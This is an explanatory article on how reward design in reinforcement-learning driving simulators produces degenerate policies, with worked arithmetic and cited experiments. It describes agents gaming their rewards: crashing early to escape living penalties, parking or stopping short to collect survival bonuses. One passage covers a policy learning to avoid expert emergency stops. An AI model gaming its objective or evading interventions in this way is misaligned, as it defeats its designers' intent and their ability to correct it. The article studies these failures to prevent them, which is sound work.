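# Degenerate policies in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: agents that crash early, stand still or drive in circles

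## How does a driving agent learn from reward, and when is its policy degenerate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, with a numerical score as feedback. In autonomous driving, it produces software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car. Most of the training happens in simulators, where collisions do no real damage. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

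Engineers can also build driving software by writing rules by hand or by training a network to copy recorded human drives. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objections to these methods: hand-written rules need a special case for every rare situation, and a copying network makes small errors that compound as the car drifts away from anything in its recordings. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise on the consequences of its own errors, but the result depends heavily on how the designer scores the driving. If the formula gives more points for standing at the kerb than for reaching the destination, a good learning algorithm will produce an agent that stays parked.

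### From observation to return

Training runs as a loop over short time steps, often a tenth of a second each. At every step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the simulator updates the world, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. In those papers, the observation may be a forward camera image, a bird's-eye map of nearby lanes and vehicles, or a short list of numbers such as speed, heading and distance from the lane centre. The action is most often a steering value together with a throttle or brake value. In some designs, the agent instead chooses from a few manoeuvres, such as changing to the left lane, and a conventional controller carries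 it out.

One training drive, from the start until something ends it, is an episode. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return, and the return is what the learning algorithm tries to raise. Most algorithms weight the sum so that later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when a task might go on for ever. With a fixed maximum number of steps, γ can equal 1, though many researchers keep it lower anyway. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward 25 seconds away counts for about 8 per cent of its undiscounted value. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats discounting as an aid to the learning method, not as part of the problem. On that view, the undiscounted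 sum of rewards defines what a good drive is, even though nearly all the driving papers it examined discount during training.

A single reward gives little information about the action just before it. An agent that brakes too late receives no penalty until the impact, a second or two after the mistake. Many algorithms therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the future return from a given state if the agent keeps to its present policy. In what Delavari and colleagues describe as actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates value. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the old state with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the new state. Suppose the critic gave the old state a value of 100, the step brought a reward of 1, and the new state has an estimated value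 of 104. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 104, or about 104, so the step went roughly 4 points better than expected. The algorithm then raises the critic's estimate for the old state and makes the actor a little more likely to choose that action. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

As this repeats millions of times, the policy gradually shifts toward actions that raise the return. The reward is the only part of the procedure that is specific to driving.

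### How an episode ends

A crash or an arrival is a termination, because the ending is part of the task and no further reward can follow it. A time limit that exists only to keep training manageable is a truncation, because the drive could have continued. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the manual for Gymnasium, a common programming interface between simulators and learning code, sets the target for the value estimate to the last reward alone after a termination. After a truncation, it adds γ times the value of the state in which the drive stopped.

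Older versions of the interface reported both endings through one signal, "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the developers split it in two because many programs treated a time limit like a crash, an error that changes what the agent learns. However, if the time limit is part of the task, as in a contest to get as far as possible in a minute, then reaching it is a termination, and the agent's observations need to include the remaining time.

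In the CARLA papers, episodes commonly end when the car collides, arrives, reaches the time limit, strays too far from its lane or commits a traffic violation. In some set-ups they also end when the car stands still for too long. Without that rule, an episode with a motionless car can continue until the time limit. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation of another open-source driving simulator, includes a test that applies zero steering and zero throttle at every step. With a limit of 500 steps, the episode lasts exactly 500 steps and ends in truncation. With the limit removed, the test checks that neither termination nor truncation occurs in 999 steps.

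### The parts of a driving reward

A driving reward is usually a weighted sum in which four kinds of term recur: a constant at every step, a reward for progress or speed, a penalty for collisions, and a bonus for arrival. A negative constant is called a living penalty and is meant to make the agent hurry, while a positive one is called a survival bonus. Delavari and colleagues list both among the less common terms, the first as a regular penalty per time step and the second as a small bonus for each step without a collision.

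MetaDrive's default reward has all of these except the constant. The car earns 1 point per metre along its lane toward the destination, plus a speed term of 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of the maximum, 80 km/h. Arrival brings 10 points. Hitting a vehicle or an object, or leaving the road, brings −5. (The arrival or crash figure replaces whatever else the car would have earned on that last step, which hardly matters.)

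The speed term effectively rewards distance, because speed summed over time is distance. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it adds about 0.045 points per metre, however fast the car goes. Unlike the progress term, it counts metres driven in any direction.

Designers reward progress as well as arrival because a beginner never arrives. Knox and colleagues note that much of the value of a drive lies at its end, and an agent that has only ever crashed in the first hundred metres has no experience of the arrival bonus. Rewards along the way give it something to improve on. For the same reason, designers reward good habits, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This is called reward shaping, which means adding reward to guide learning rather than to measure the desired outcome. Staying in the middle of the lane is not the purpose of a drive, but penalties for straying from it are among the most frequent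 terms in the CARLA papers, together with speed terms and collision penalties.

### A 250-metre route

Suppose a route is 250 metres long, each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and an episode is limited to 500 steps, or 50 seconds. A car at a steady 10 m/s covers one metre per step and arrives after 250 steps. Let c be the reward per step, w the reward per metre, P the collision penalty and B the arrival bonus. Without discounting, a car that crashes at step k earns a total reward of kc, plus w for each metre it has covered, minus P. At a steady 10 m/s, that distance is k metres.

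| Drive | Return | With c = 0, w = 1, P = 5, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Park until the limit | 500c | 0 |
| Arrive at 10 m/s | 250c + 250w + B | 260 |
| Crash at step k, having driven at 10 m/s | kc + kw − P | 120 (for k = 125) |

The right-hand column uses MetaDrive's default weights without the speed term. Arriving scores highest by far, as it should. Crashing halfway scores second, well above staying parked, though few passengers would prefer a crash to staying parked. Knox and colleagues found that seven of the nine published rewards they could test this way also rank crashing above staying parked.

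Many other drives are possible. For example, the car could drive slowly, at 5 m/s, and arrive on the last step, for a total reward of 500c + 250w + B. If c is positive, that is more than it would get by parking or by driving briskly.

Discounting can also reorder the table. With c = 1, w = 0 and B = 100, parking scores 500 and arriving 350 without discounting. At γ = 0.99, the second half of the parked car's 50 seconds is worth only about 7 points and the arrival bonus about 8, so arriving scores slightly higher, at 100.1 to 99.3. The plain sums therefore show what the written reward ranks highest, but predicting what a learner with a particular γ will prefer takes a second calculation.

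### Degenerate, undertrained or stuck

A degenerate policy earns a high return under the written reward but fails the driving task the designer intended. Identifying one requires measuring both the return and something outside the reward, such as the share of drives that reach the destination or CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Researchers also use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming when an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. Knox and colleagues object that both terms unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

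Bad driving alone does not make a policy degenerate in this sense. An undertrained policy drives badly and also earns little reward, and more or better training would improve both. Jaeger and colleagues took Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA, and raised its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) to 25 times the original, leaving the other settings alone. The driving score fell from 22 to 2. They call the outcome "a degenerate policy", which shows how loosely the field uses the word. The fault lay in the training, because Roach scored 34 with the same reward function and different training parameters.

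A policy can also get stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that any small change makes worse even though a very different behaviour would be much better. Collision penalties can create one. If P in the example rises to 1,000 and the other values stay the same, arriving still returns 260 and parking 0, so the reward ranks the drives correctly. But an inexperienced agent that crashes at step 50 gets −950. If all its failures are like that, it must complete nearly four drives in five before driving returns more on average than parking. Until then, parking is the best policy within its reach. Knox and colleagues call this a "conservative local optimum of not moving" and suggest that a better starting policy or careful shaping may get the agent past it.

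Something similar happened to Roach when Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch, the number of samples used for each update, from 256 to 1,024. Its driving score dropped from 34 to 2. On many routes the car stood still, which earned good rewards for position and orientation but a poor one for speed. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so the policy was undertrained as well as stuck. They hypothesize that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help the policy escape this behavior. They report driving scores but no returns for these runs, so it is an inference that the motionless car earned a relatively low return. The inference is fair, since training with the same reward and smaller batches produced cars that drove.

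Roach's reward includes a term for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays still through the green phase soon earns the full speed reward again. Some of the policies learned to do this. Here the failure does earn reward, and the return is large.

Even so, this kind of failure is not always easy to distinguish from a local optimum. Jaeger and colleagues use that term for the green-light case too, and in many of their training runs the agent eventually stopped behaving this way, which suggests that driving on brought more reward. The finished policy still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because stopping at the next red would be rewarded. Too little training does not easily explain this remaining slowness.

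The plainest degenerate cases avoid this ambiguity because a line of the table other than arrival has the largest return. The cases differ in which reward term causes this. A negative c lowers the return at every step, so it favours whatever ends the episode soonest, while a positive c favours prolonging the episode. The progress weight w rewards metres travelled. If the code also counts metres that don't bring the car closer to its destination, the table needs a fourth line for a car that keeps moving until the limit without arriving. How large c or w must be to change the order of the returns depends on P and B.

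## Why would a driving agent crash on purpose?

A driving agent crashes "on purpose" only in the sense that training makes crashing more likely when it raises the return. This can happen with a living penalty, which lowers the agent's reward at every step until a crash ends the episode. If the remaining living penalties would add up to more than the collision penalty, the agent gets a higher return by crashing.

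### When a crash scores higher

Take the 250-metre route again, with a living penalty of c = −0.1 per step, no progress reward (w = 0) and an arrival bonus B of 10. A car that crashes at step k has paid |c| for k steps and then pays the collision penalty P. A parked car pays |c| until the time limit T, here 500 steps. Crashing therefore scores higher than parking when

P < |c|(T − k)

The right-hand side is the total of the living penalties that the crash avoids. A car that arrives at step n pays for n steps and collects B, so crashing scores higher than arriving when

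P + B < |c|(n − k)

Suppose the car can go no faster than 10 m/s on this road, so it needs at least 250 steps to arrive, and the earliest it can hit something is step 20, two seconds into the drive.

| Drive | P = 10 | P = 20 | P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at step 20 | −12 | −22 | −52 |
| Arrive at step 250 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Park until step 500 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

With P = 10, crashing earns the highest return available. More training would not fix this, because the algorithm would only get better at finding the crash. The agent would also learn to crash sooner, because each step of delay lowers the return by another 0.1.

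Arriving scores higher than crashing once P exceeds 13, so at P = 20 arrival has the highest return, as it should. But an agent that cannot yet drive still scores higher by crashing than by parking, and higher by crashing at once than by trying to drive. If its failed attempts end in a collision at step 100, each returns −30, compared with −22 for crashing at step 20. Trying to drive has a higher average return than hitting the nearest obstacle only if the agent completes more than 53 per cent of its attempts.

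That early crash is worse than parking only if the crash penalty P is above 48. At P = 50, a beginner therefore parks, and it must complete about 22 per cent of its attempts before driving earns more reward than parking. At P = 1,000, it must complete 97 per cent. A large penalty prevents the early crash but makes the local optimum of parking harder to leave.

A progress reward affects the choice between crashing and arriving more than the choice between crashing and parking. At w = 0.1 per metre, the progress reward cancels the living penalty for a car moving at 10 m/s. With P = 10, arriving then returns 10 and crashing at step 20 returns −10, so a competent driver has no reason to crash. The parked car still returns −50, so a beginner that compares only crashing with parking should crash.

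### What discounting changes

These sums are undiscounted. With a discount factor γ, the condition for preferring a crash to parking becomes

P < |c|(γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−k))

The right-hand side never exceeds |c|γ/(1 − γ), however long the episode is. For |c| = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 9.9. The exact threshold for a crash at step 20 of 500 is about 9.8, compared with 48 without discounting. The threshold for preferring a crash to arriving also falls, from 13 to about 7.9.

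So with P = 10, crashing goes from the best drive in the undiscounted table to the worst, returning −10.1 against −9.9 for parking and −8.4 for arriving. This discount factor almost erases the parked car's last 30 seconds but barely reduces the collision penalty, which is only two seconds away. At γ = 0.999 the threshold for parking rises back to about 38. Raising γ to give a distant destination more weight may therefore bring back the early crash, even if the reward is unchanged.

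### The ring-road case

The clearest report of the behaviour is *Reward Redesign*, a page in one project's own web documentation. It is not a reviewed paper, and it gives no collision rates, learning curves or number of training runs. The project uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common actor-critic method, to train a car to keep traffic flowing smoothly around a ring road in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator.

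At each step, the reward is the negative sum of squared errors, divided by 100. The errors are how far each vehicle's speed is from a target of 15 m/s, how far the learning car's gap to the vehicle ahead is from the desired gap, and the learning car's acceleration. The reward is zero when every error is zero and negative otherwise, so it acts as a living penalty of varying size.

SUMO normally overrides commands that would cause a collision, and the agent had come to rely on this by always accelerating. The developer switched the overrides off, and the agent began to crash. According to *Reward Redesign*, the reward was about −0.5 per step over an episode of 5,000 steps, and a collision cost 1. A crash at step 100 therefore avoids about 2,450 points of penalties for a price of 1. (An early version also charged up to 10 points for a gap under 5 metres, which raises the price of a crash, but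 only in the moments before impact.)

According to the page, the agent learned to collide early as "an escape from the stream of negative rewards". The arithmetic supports this for any discount factor the project is likely to have used. With a reward of −0.5 per step, a crash penalty of 1 is too small to deter a crash if the discount factor γ is above two-thirds, and an agent with a γ lower than that would look only a few tenths of a second ahead.

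An agent that drove well enough would still do better by driving on, since perfect traffic incurs no penalty, but it would have to drive almost perfectly. At γ = 0.99, crashing for a penalty of 1 is better than continuing to lose little more than 0.01 per step, which is roughly the loss when a single vehicle is 1 m/s off the target speed and everything else is perfect. *Flow* (2017), which presents a framework for training traffic controllers in SUMO, explains why that standard is hard to reach on a ring. Evenly flowing traffic is unstable, so in the classic experiment, 22 human drivers on a 230-metre circle produce stop-and-go waves without any obstacle or lane change.

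The arithmetic shows why the reward could favor crashing, but the evidence that it caused these crashes is weaker. The developer first blamed an emergency-braking filter that looked only 0.1 seconds ahead, too short a time to detect a car that was closing fast. A second safety layer also failed, but it worked after the developer rewrote the reward so that it could not go below zero. This is the best evidence that the reward was the cause. However, the proposed redesign also keeps SUMO's own collision avoidance on, which would prevent many crashes under any reward, so a clean test would need to change only the reward.

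### Can a fixed penalty be large enough?

*Reward Redesign* claims that no fixed collision penalty can robustly solve the problem, because the size required depends on the length of the episode and the scale of the reward. Without discounting, it does depend on both. If the time limit doubles, a parked or badly driven car has slightly more than twice as many penalties left to avoid by crashing at any given step, and the collision penalty needed to deter a crash rises in the same proportion.

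Discounting removes most of the threshold's dependence on episode length. At −0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, the threshold cannot exceed 49.5, whether the episode lasts 5,000 steps or 5 million, so a crash penalty of 50 would be enough.

The penalty needed still depends on the scale of the rewards. The loss of 0.5 is typical, but a car in a bad enough position loses far more. In the page's four-vehicle example, the largest possible loss is about 8.8 per step, so deterring a crash from every position at γ = 0.99 would take a penalty of about 870. Adding vehicles raises this figure, because the sum includes the speed errors of all but the lead vehicle. A sufficient fixed penalty exists for any given reward and γ, so the claim is too strong as mathematics, but it is reasonable as practical advice. The designer has to recompute the penalty after every change to the weights, the traffic or the discount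 factor, and a penalty large enough for the worst position is far larger than the rewards of ordinary driving.

The developer also tried reporting a collision as a truncation, so that the estimated value of the final state would still count. If the critic estimates that value at −50, the learner no longer treats the crash as an escape from later penalties. According to the page, this change adds complexity and leaves the underlying incentive in place. That is correct for the reward as written, since a crash still ends the actual penalties, but it is less clear for the learner, which follows its estimates. Those estimates are weak here because no drive continues past a collision, so no data ever corrects the critic's estimate of what would have followed.

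A recent experiment isolates the effect of termination, in a case where it makes the agent avoid ending the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) considers an agent that an expert can halt with an emergency stop. The experiment set the reward for interventions to zero and treated each stop as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed, because a stop cut off reward that it would otherwise have collected. The paper uses truncation instead, for much the same reason as the ring-road developer. Even when the designer assigns no reward to an ending, termination gives the agent a reason to avoid it if the reward it cuts off is positive, and to seek it if that reward is negative.

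### The condition applied to other rewards

*Car Racing*, a simple racing game that researchers often use as a first test of learning from images, has the same living penalty as the example. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page, the agent loses 0.1 per frame, an episode lasts at most 1,000 frames, and driving far off the track ends it with a reward of −100. A car that sits still until the limit also loses 100. Leaving the playfield therefore never scores better than sitting still, though without discounting the difference is only the living penalties from the frames before the exit. Doubling the time limit alone would make an early exit score up to 100 points more than sitting still.

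One published driving reward that Knox and colleagues examined has nearly the same numbers as the worked example: −0.1 per step, −10 for a collision, a limit of 500 steps and γ = 0.99. With that discount factor, the collision penalty is just above the roughly 9.8 needed to deter a crash at step 20, but it is far below the 48 needed without discounting. The reward also includes a speed term, so these thresholds are only a first approximation.

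*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a study of driving in CARLA, has a much stricter collision penalty of 500, but at every step of 0.05 seconds its reward also subtracts the difference between the car's speed along the route and a target of 5. A stationary car loses 5 points per step from this term alone, or 1,000 by the time the episode ends after ten seconds below a low-speed threshold. Crashing at step 20 would avoid 900 of that loss but incur the 500 penalty. With γ = 0.99, the avoided losses are worth only about 414, so parking is the better choice, but with γ = 0.997 they are worth about 694, so crashing is better. Reaching the goal earns 200, and a car at the target speed loses nothing under this term, so a competent driver has no reason to crash at either value and the danger is confined to early training. Nothing suggests that the study's agents behaved this way.

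The size of the collision penalty matters less when the agent has no negative rewards to escape by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues reward their agent at each step for the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by factors for good driving, and subtract 1 for a collision, the same penalty as in the ring-road project. Jaeger and colleagues' agent never receives a negative reward for a step without a violation, so crashing can only lose it future rewards and the extra point.

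The other way to keep an agent from avoiding later penalties by crashing is to continue the episode after a crash. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. The episode continues after either one, so the agent can be penalized again.

### Published reports are rare

Published driving research contains little direct evidence of early crashing. Knox and colleagues saw no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the 19 papers they reviewed. They suspect that researchers find such failures by trial and error and adjust the reward before publication. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had worked this way. A car that drives straight into the nearest wall is easy to notice, so the absence of this failure from published papers is weak evidence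 about how often it happens during development.

The nearest published demonstration uses a simulated inverted pendulum. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps how the pendulum's score varies with the controls, with and without a rule that ends the episode when the pendulum strays too far. Such rules are popular because they usually make learning much faster. When every reward is zero or more, the rule makes the landscape smoother and the best controls easier to find. When the pendulum receives penalties instead, the rule adds a false optimum at which the controller lets the episode end as soon as possible. The paper argues that earlier work does not emphasise this danger enough.

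### Why adding a constant changes the best policy

Some developers design rewards to prevent this problem. The documentation for highway-env, a collection of simplified driving environments for reinforcement learning, is the Farama Foundation's *Rewards*. It forbids negative rewards on the grounds that an agent that can find no satisfactory way to drive may otherwise prefer to end an episode early by causing a collision. The developers rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They do not apply the rule in the Parking environment, where the reward is minus a measure of distance from the target position, minus a collision term, so it is never positive.

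Flow's code follows the same principle. Its main speed reward is the largest possible deviation from the target speed minus the actual deviation, with negative results set to zero. This is explicitly meant to make ending an episode early through a collision a punishment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a standard form for documenting rewards, describes a hypothetical motorway controller based on Flow and explains the positive constant in its reward in the same way. That reward can fall below zero, however, if the penalties for following too closely exceed the constant, and the agent can then have an incentive to crash again.

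The highway-env note also says that scaling and shifting rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true of scaling, because multiplying every reward, including penalties and bonuses, by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and keeps the returns in the same order. But shifting can change the best policy. If it couldn't, subtracting a constant could never make a crash attractive, and the ban would be pointless.

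Shifting the reward, by contrast, can change which policy is best, because adding a constant d to every step adds d times the number of steps to the return. If every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount and their order doesn't change. The order also stays the same in a discounted task that never ends, where every policy gains d/(1 − γ). But when the agent can end the episode, a crash at step 20 gains 20d, arriving gains 250d and parking gains 500d. With P = 10 and B = 10, as in the first column of the earlier table, two small shifts produce three different best policies.

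| Added to each step | Resulting c | Crash at step 20 | Arrive at step 250 | Park until step 500 | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −12 | −15 | −50 | Crash |
| 0.1 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 | Arrive |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −8 | 35 | 50 | Park |

To keep the order, the designer would have to add the constant for the missing steps too, giving another 480d to the car that crashed at step 20 and another 250d to the car that arrived.

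Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this result. They study an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour, because the value of death stays at zero while the values of the alternatives fall.

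A simulated crash differs from death in this sense because the agent receives the penalty P when it crashes, and most driving rewards include at least one positive term, for arriving or for progress. The theorem therefore describes the extreme case with no crash penalty and no positive rewards, and the inequalities above account for both. Martin and colleagues also warn that their idealised agents cannot be computed, so real ones may behave differently. The step that matters for driving still holds without the idealisation, because learning code also assigns a future value of zero after a termination.

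In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns a number, the potential, to every state. At each step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to γ times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the task never ends or if every episode ends in a state with potential zero. Otherwise, the final state's potential remains in the return, and because it can differ between endings, it can change which policy is best.

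A living penalty is the simplest example. If every state has a potential of 10 and γ = 0.99, each step adds a reward of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. For the guarantee to hold, the final state must have potential zero, so the last step adds −10 instead of −0.1. The extra penalty is 9.9, equal to the ceiling on the collision penalty found earlier. Applying this extra penalty to every ending, including arrival, would completely cancel the effect of the living penalty. If it applies only to crashes, the living penalty no longer gives the agent a reason to crash, but still gives it a reason to arrive soon.

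A negative constant in the reward is harmless if the episode ends only when the agent succeeds. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), which describes a method for learning rewards from human judgements, makes all rewards negative in a landing task for this reason. A driving episode can end in either arrival or a crash, and a negative constant favours whichever ending is closer.

A reward learned from examples can also end up positive or negative by accident. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for methods that learn this way, includes two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if each step gives a reward of 1, and end the episode at once if each step gives −1. Many implementations of imitation learning, which trains an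 agent to copy demonstrations, mishandle the value of final states and so favour either early or late endings. An algorithm biased toward early endings does well on the −1 task and badly on the other, so a good score on one task may reflect the bias rather than skill.

highway-env's own rescaling is a shift of this kind. Its usual reward pays a at top speed and nothing at the lowest speed in the range, and subtracts b for a collision. Stretching the interval from −b to a onto the interval from 0 to 1 gives a car at that lowest speed b/(a + b) per step for not having crashed. If a and b are equal, the slowest car collects half the maximum reward at every step. The agent no longer has anything to gain by crashing, and much of its income is now a survival bonus.

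## Why would a driving agent stop and never move again?

A survival bonus, which highway-env and Flow use to discourage early crashes, also gives the agent a reason not to reach its destination, because arrival ends the episode, and with it the bonus, just as a crash does. Even when no step earns a reward, an agent can learn to stand still if collisions are penalized. The behavior looks the same in both cases, so the reward formula is the only way to tell which is the cause.

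### When every step earns a bonus

On the 250-metre route with c = +0.1 per step, no progress reward and an arrival bonus of 10, parking returns 50 points and driving to the destination at 10 m/s returns 35, as in the earlier table of shifted rewards. The car loses 25 points of later per-step bonuses by arriving and gains only the 10-point arrival bonus.

For a route of L metres, a time limit of T steps and an arrival at step n, arriving scores higher than parking at the start when

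wL + B > c(T − n)

Here that means 250w + B must exceed 25. A progress reward of 0.1 per metre meets this condition by bringing the left-hand side to 35, but it gives the car a reason only to leave the start, not to finish. The car can drive 249 metres, collect nearly all the progress reward and park just short of the destination.

| Drive, with c = 0.1 and B = 10 | w = 0 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
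| Park at the start until step 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Arrive at step 250 | 35 | 60 |
| Drive 249 metres, then park until step 500 | 50 | 74.9 |
| Drive at 5 m/s and arrive at step 500 | 60 | 85 |

With w = 0.1, stopping short scores almost 15 points more than arriving promptly. Both cars have earned practically the same progress reward, so it no longer affects the comparison. Arriving promptly scores higher only when B + w exceeds 25, which in practice requires a larger arrival bonus.

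The slow car that arrives on the last step still has the highest return in both columns. On routes of varying length, an agent can time its arrival this way only if its observations include the remaining time.

Discounting shrinks the later bonuses just as it shrank the later penalties. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, they never total more than 9.9, and the car arriving at step 250 gives up about 9.1, so an arrival bonus of 10 is just enough. But the four returns in the w = 0 column now all lie between 9.93 and 10.01. Training noise can easily hide a difference that small, so the learner could plausibly settle on any of the four drives.

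At γ = 0.999, the car gives up about 22 points by arriving, so a bonus of 10 is too small again. If the code treats the time limit as a truncation, the learner also counts bonuses beyond step 500, and the arrival bonus must exceed 99.9. That threshold is four times the one calculated from the undiscounted sum for a single 500-step episode.

### Bonuses in published driving rewards

*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses a constant of this kind to train a model of human drivers. Each vehicle has a base reward of 2 and loses points for strong acceleration, for a speed below zero or above the maximum, and for a collision in which it should have yielded. A speed of zero carries no penalty, so with these terms alone, a car parked away from other traffic would collect the full base reward, the highest possible score.

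The design also sets a minimum speed, chosen so that the car could still avoid a collision by braking gently at 1 m/s². For a stationary obstacle at distance d and braking rate a, this speed is v = √(2ad), which gives 10 m/s at 50 metres and 2 m/s at 2 metres. The car therefore has to move on an open road but can slow down without a penalty when approaching a stop line or a slower vehicle.

Another option is to give the constant reward only to moving cars. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a vehicle receives up to 0.00025 for each step at 2.5 m/s or more, with less for pointing away from the direction of the road and nothing for pointing backwards. This reward doesn't increase with speed above 2.5 m/s, but the penalty for hitting another vehicle does, and at 15 m/s it is twice what it is at 2.5 m/s. On these two terms alone, the agent has no reason to drive faster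 than 2.5 m/s.

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) tried a bonus for moving at any speed and then abandoned it. The bonus went to an ordinary car, which the adversarial agents were trained to make crash, for every second it spent at a positive speed. The researchers trained the ordinary car with PPO in highway-env, on a four-lane motorway in episodes of about 40 seconds. With the bonus, it learned to avoid collisions, but they found it "too conservative", with no tendency to drive fast.

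The reward alone can lead an agent to drive slowly, even when training works correctly. Suppose each second at a positive speed earns 1 point and a collision subtracts 1. In a 40-second episode, a slow car that never crashes earns 40 points. A fast car that never crashes also earns 40, but one that crashes halfway through one episode in ten averages 37.9. Slow driving therefore maximizes this reward, and it is the better choice whenever driving faster adds any risk of a collision.

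The evidence is a brief remark about a discarded design. Srinivasan and colleagues describe slow driving, not a standstill, and give no speeds or learning curves for it. Their replacement reward gives 0.5 when the car accelerates or travels at top speed and nothing when it slows down or drives slowly. They say this removed the excessive caution. In early experiments, though, they set the speed reward too high, and the car did nothing but accelerate until it crashed, so they lowered the reward.

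### When only collisions count

Now suppose that c, w and B are all zero and a collision costs P. A parked car returns 0, as long as nobody hits it. A car that drives and crashes with probability q returns −qP on average. Driving can't return more than 0, so parking is as good as flawless driving and better than any driving that risks a collision, whatever the size of P. While the agent still crashes sometimes, training makes it less likely to move, and once it has stopped, it gains no reward by driving again.

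*VLM-RL* (2024) tested this reward in CARLA, with −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. It trained agents with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for varying its actions. Each algorithm had three runs of a million steps. At the end of training, the SAC agents averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 21 centimetres per episode. The best saved version from each run then drove ten fixed test routes. The SAC agents averaged 0.37 km/h and the PPO agents 0.43 km/h, and none of them reached a destination.

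The same experiment compared many other rewards, and several of them also produced cars that barely moved.

| Reward | Speed in training (km/h) | Training episodes with a collision | Speed in tests (km/h) | Test routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, SAC | 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.37 | 0% |
| Collision penalty only, PPO | 0.26 | 12% | 0.43 | 0% |
| LORD: penalty for resembling a collision | 0.08 | 9.5% | 0.17 | 0% |
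| LORD-Speed: the same plus a speed reward | 18.1 | 92% | 18.9 | 67% |
| VLM-RL's own reward | 17.4 | 68% | 19.3 | 93% |

The stationary SAC agent has the lowest collision rate in the experiment. It also has the most collisions per kilometre, a reported average of about 14,000 compared with 2.5 for VLM-RL's own reward, because it covered almost no distance.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) report near-zero speeds for the same collision-only reward in *DriveMind*. They say they gave every earlier method the same networks and training settings as their own. However, their test results for this reward are identical to those in *VLM-RL*, including the standard deviations, and their results for the other earlier methods differ only in rounding and one standard deviation. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The two papers are best treated as reporting one experiment,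 so the finding rests on three runs per algorithm.

They also disagree about how to interpret the parked car. *VLM-RL* calls standing still a local optimum, while Wasif and colleagues write that under this reward "the optimal strategy is often to stay stationary". The second description is the accurate one, because a local optimum implies a better return elsewhere and none exists here. The parked car already maximises its reward, so a longer or more exploratory training run would not find a higher return.

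The two LORD rows are the best evidence that the agent stands still because it gets no reward for moving. LORD uses a vision-language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each frame with a description of something unwanted, such as a collision. The closer the match, the lower the reward. Like the collision penalty, this discourages bad outcomes but doesn't reward the agent for going anywhere. *VLM-RL* attributes LORD's failure partly to CARLA being harder than highway-env, where LORD had worked. But with a speed reward added, the agent drove at about 18 km/h in the same simulator, so difficulty cannot be the main reason for the standstill. With the speed reward, the share of training episodes with collisions also rose from 9.5 to 92 per cent.

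Three other rewards in the experiment use a vision-language model in the opposite way, to reward frames that match a description of good driving. Their agents averaged between 0.15 and 0.47 km/h in training. *VLM-RL* attributes this to driving having no clear final state to describe, unlike robot tasks such as grasping an object. The rewards may also act like a survival bonus. A single frame doesn't show speed, so a car parked neatly in its lane can look much like one driving safely along it. If that frame earns a positive reward, the parked car earns it again at every step. This second explanation is an inference from how the rewards work, and the experiment didn't test it.

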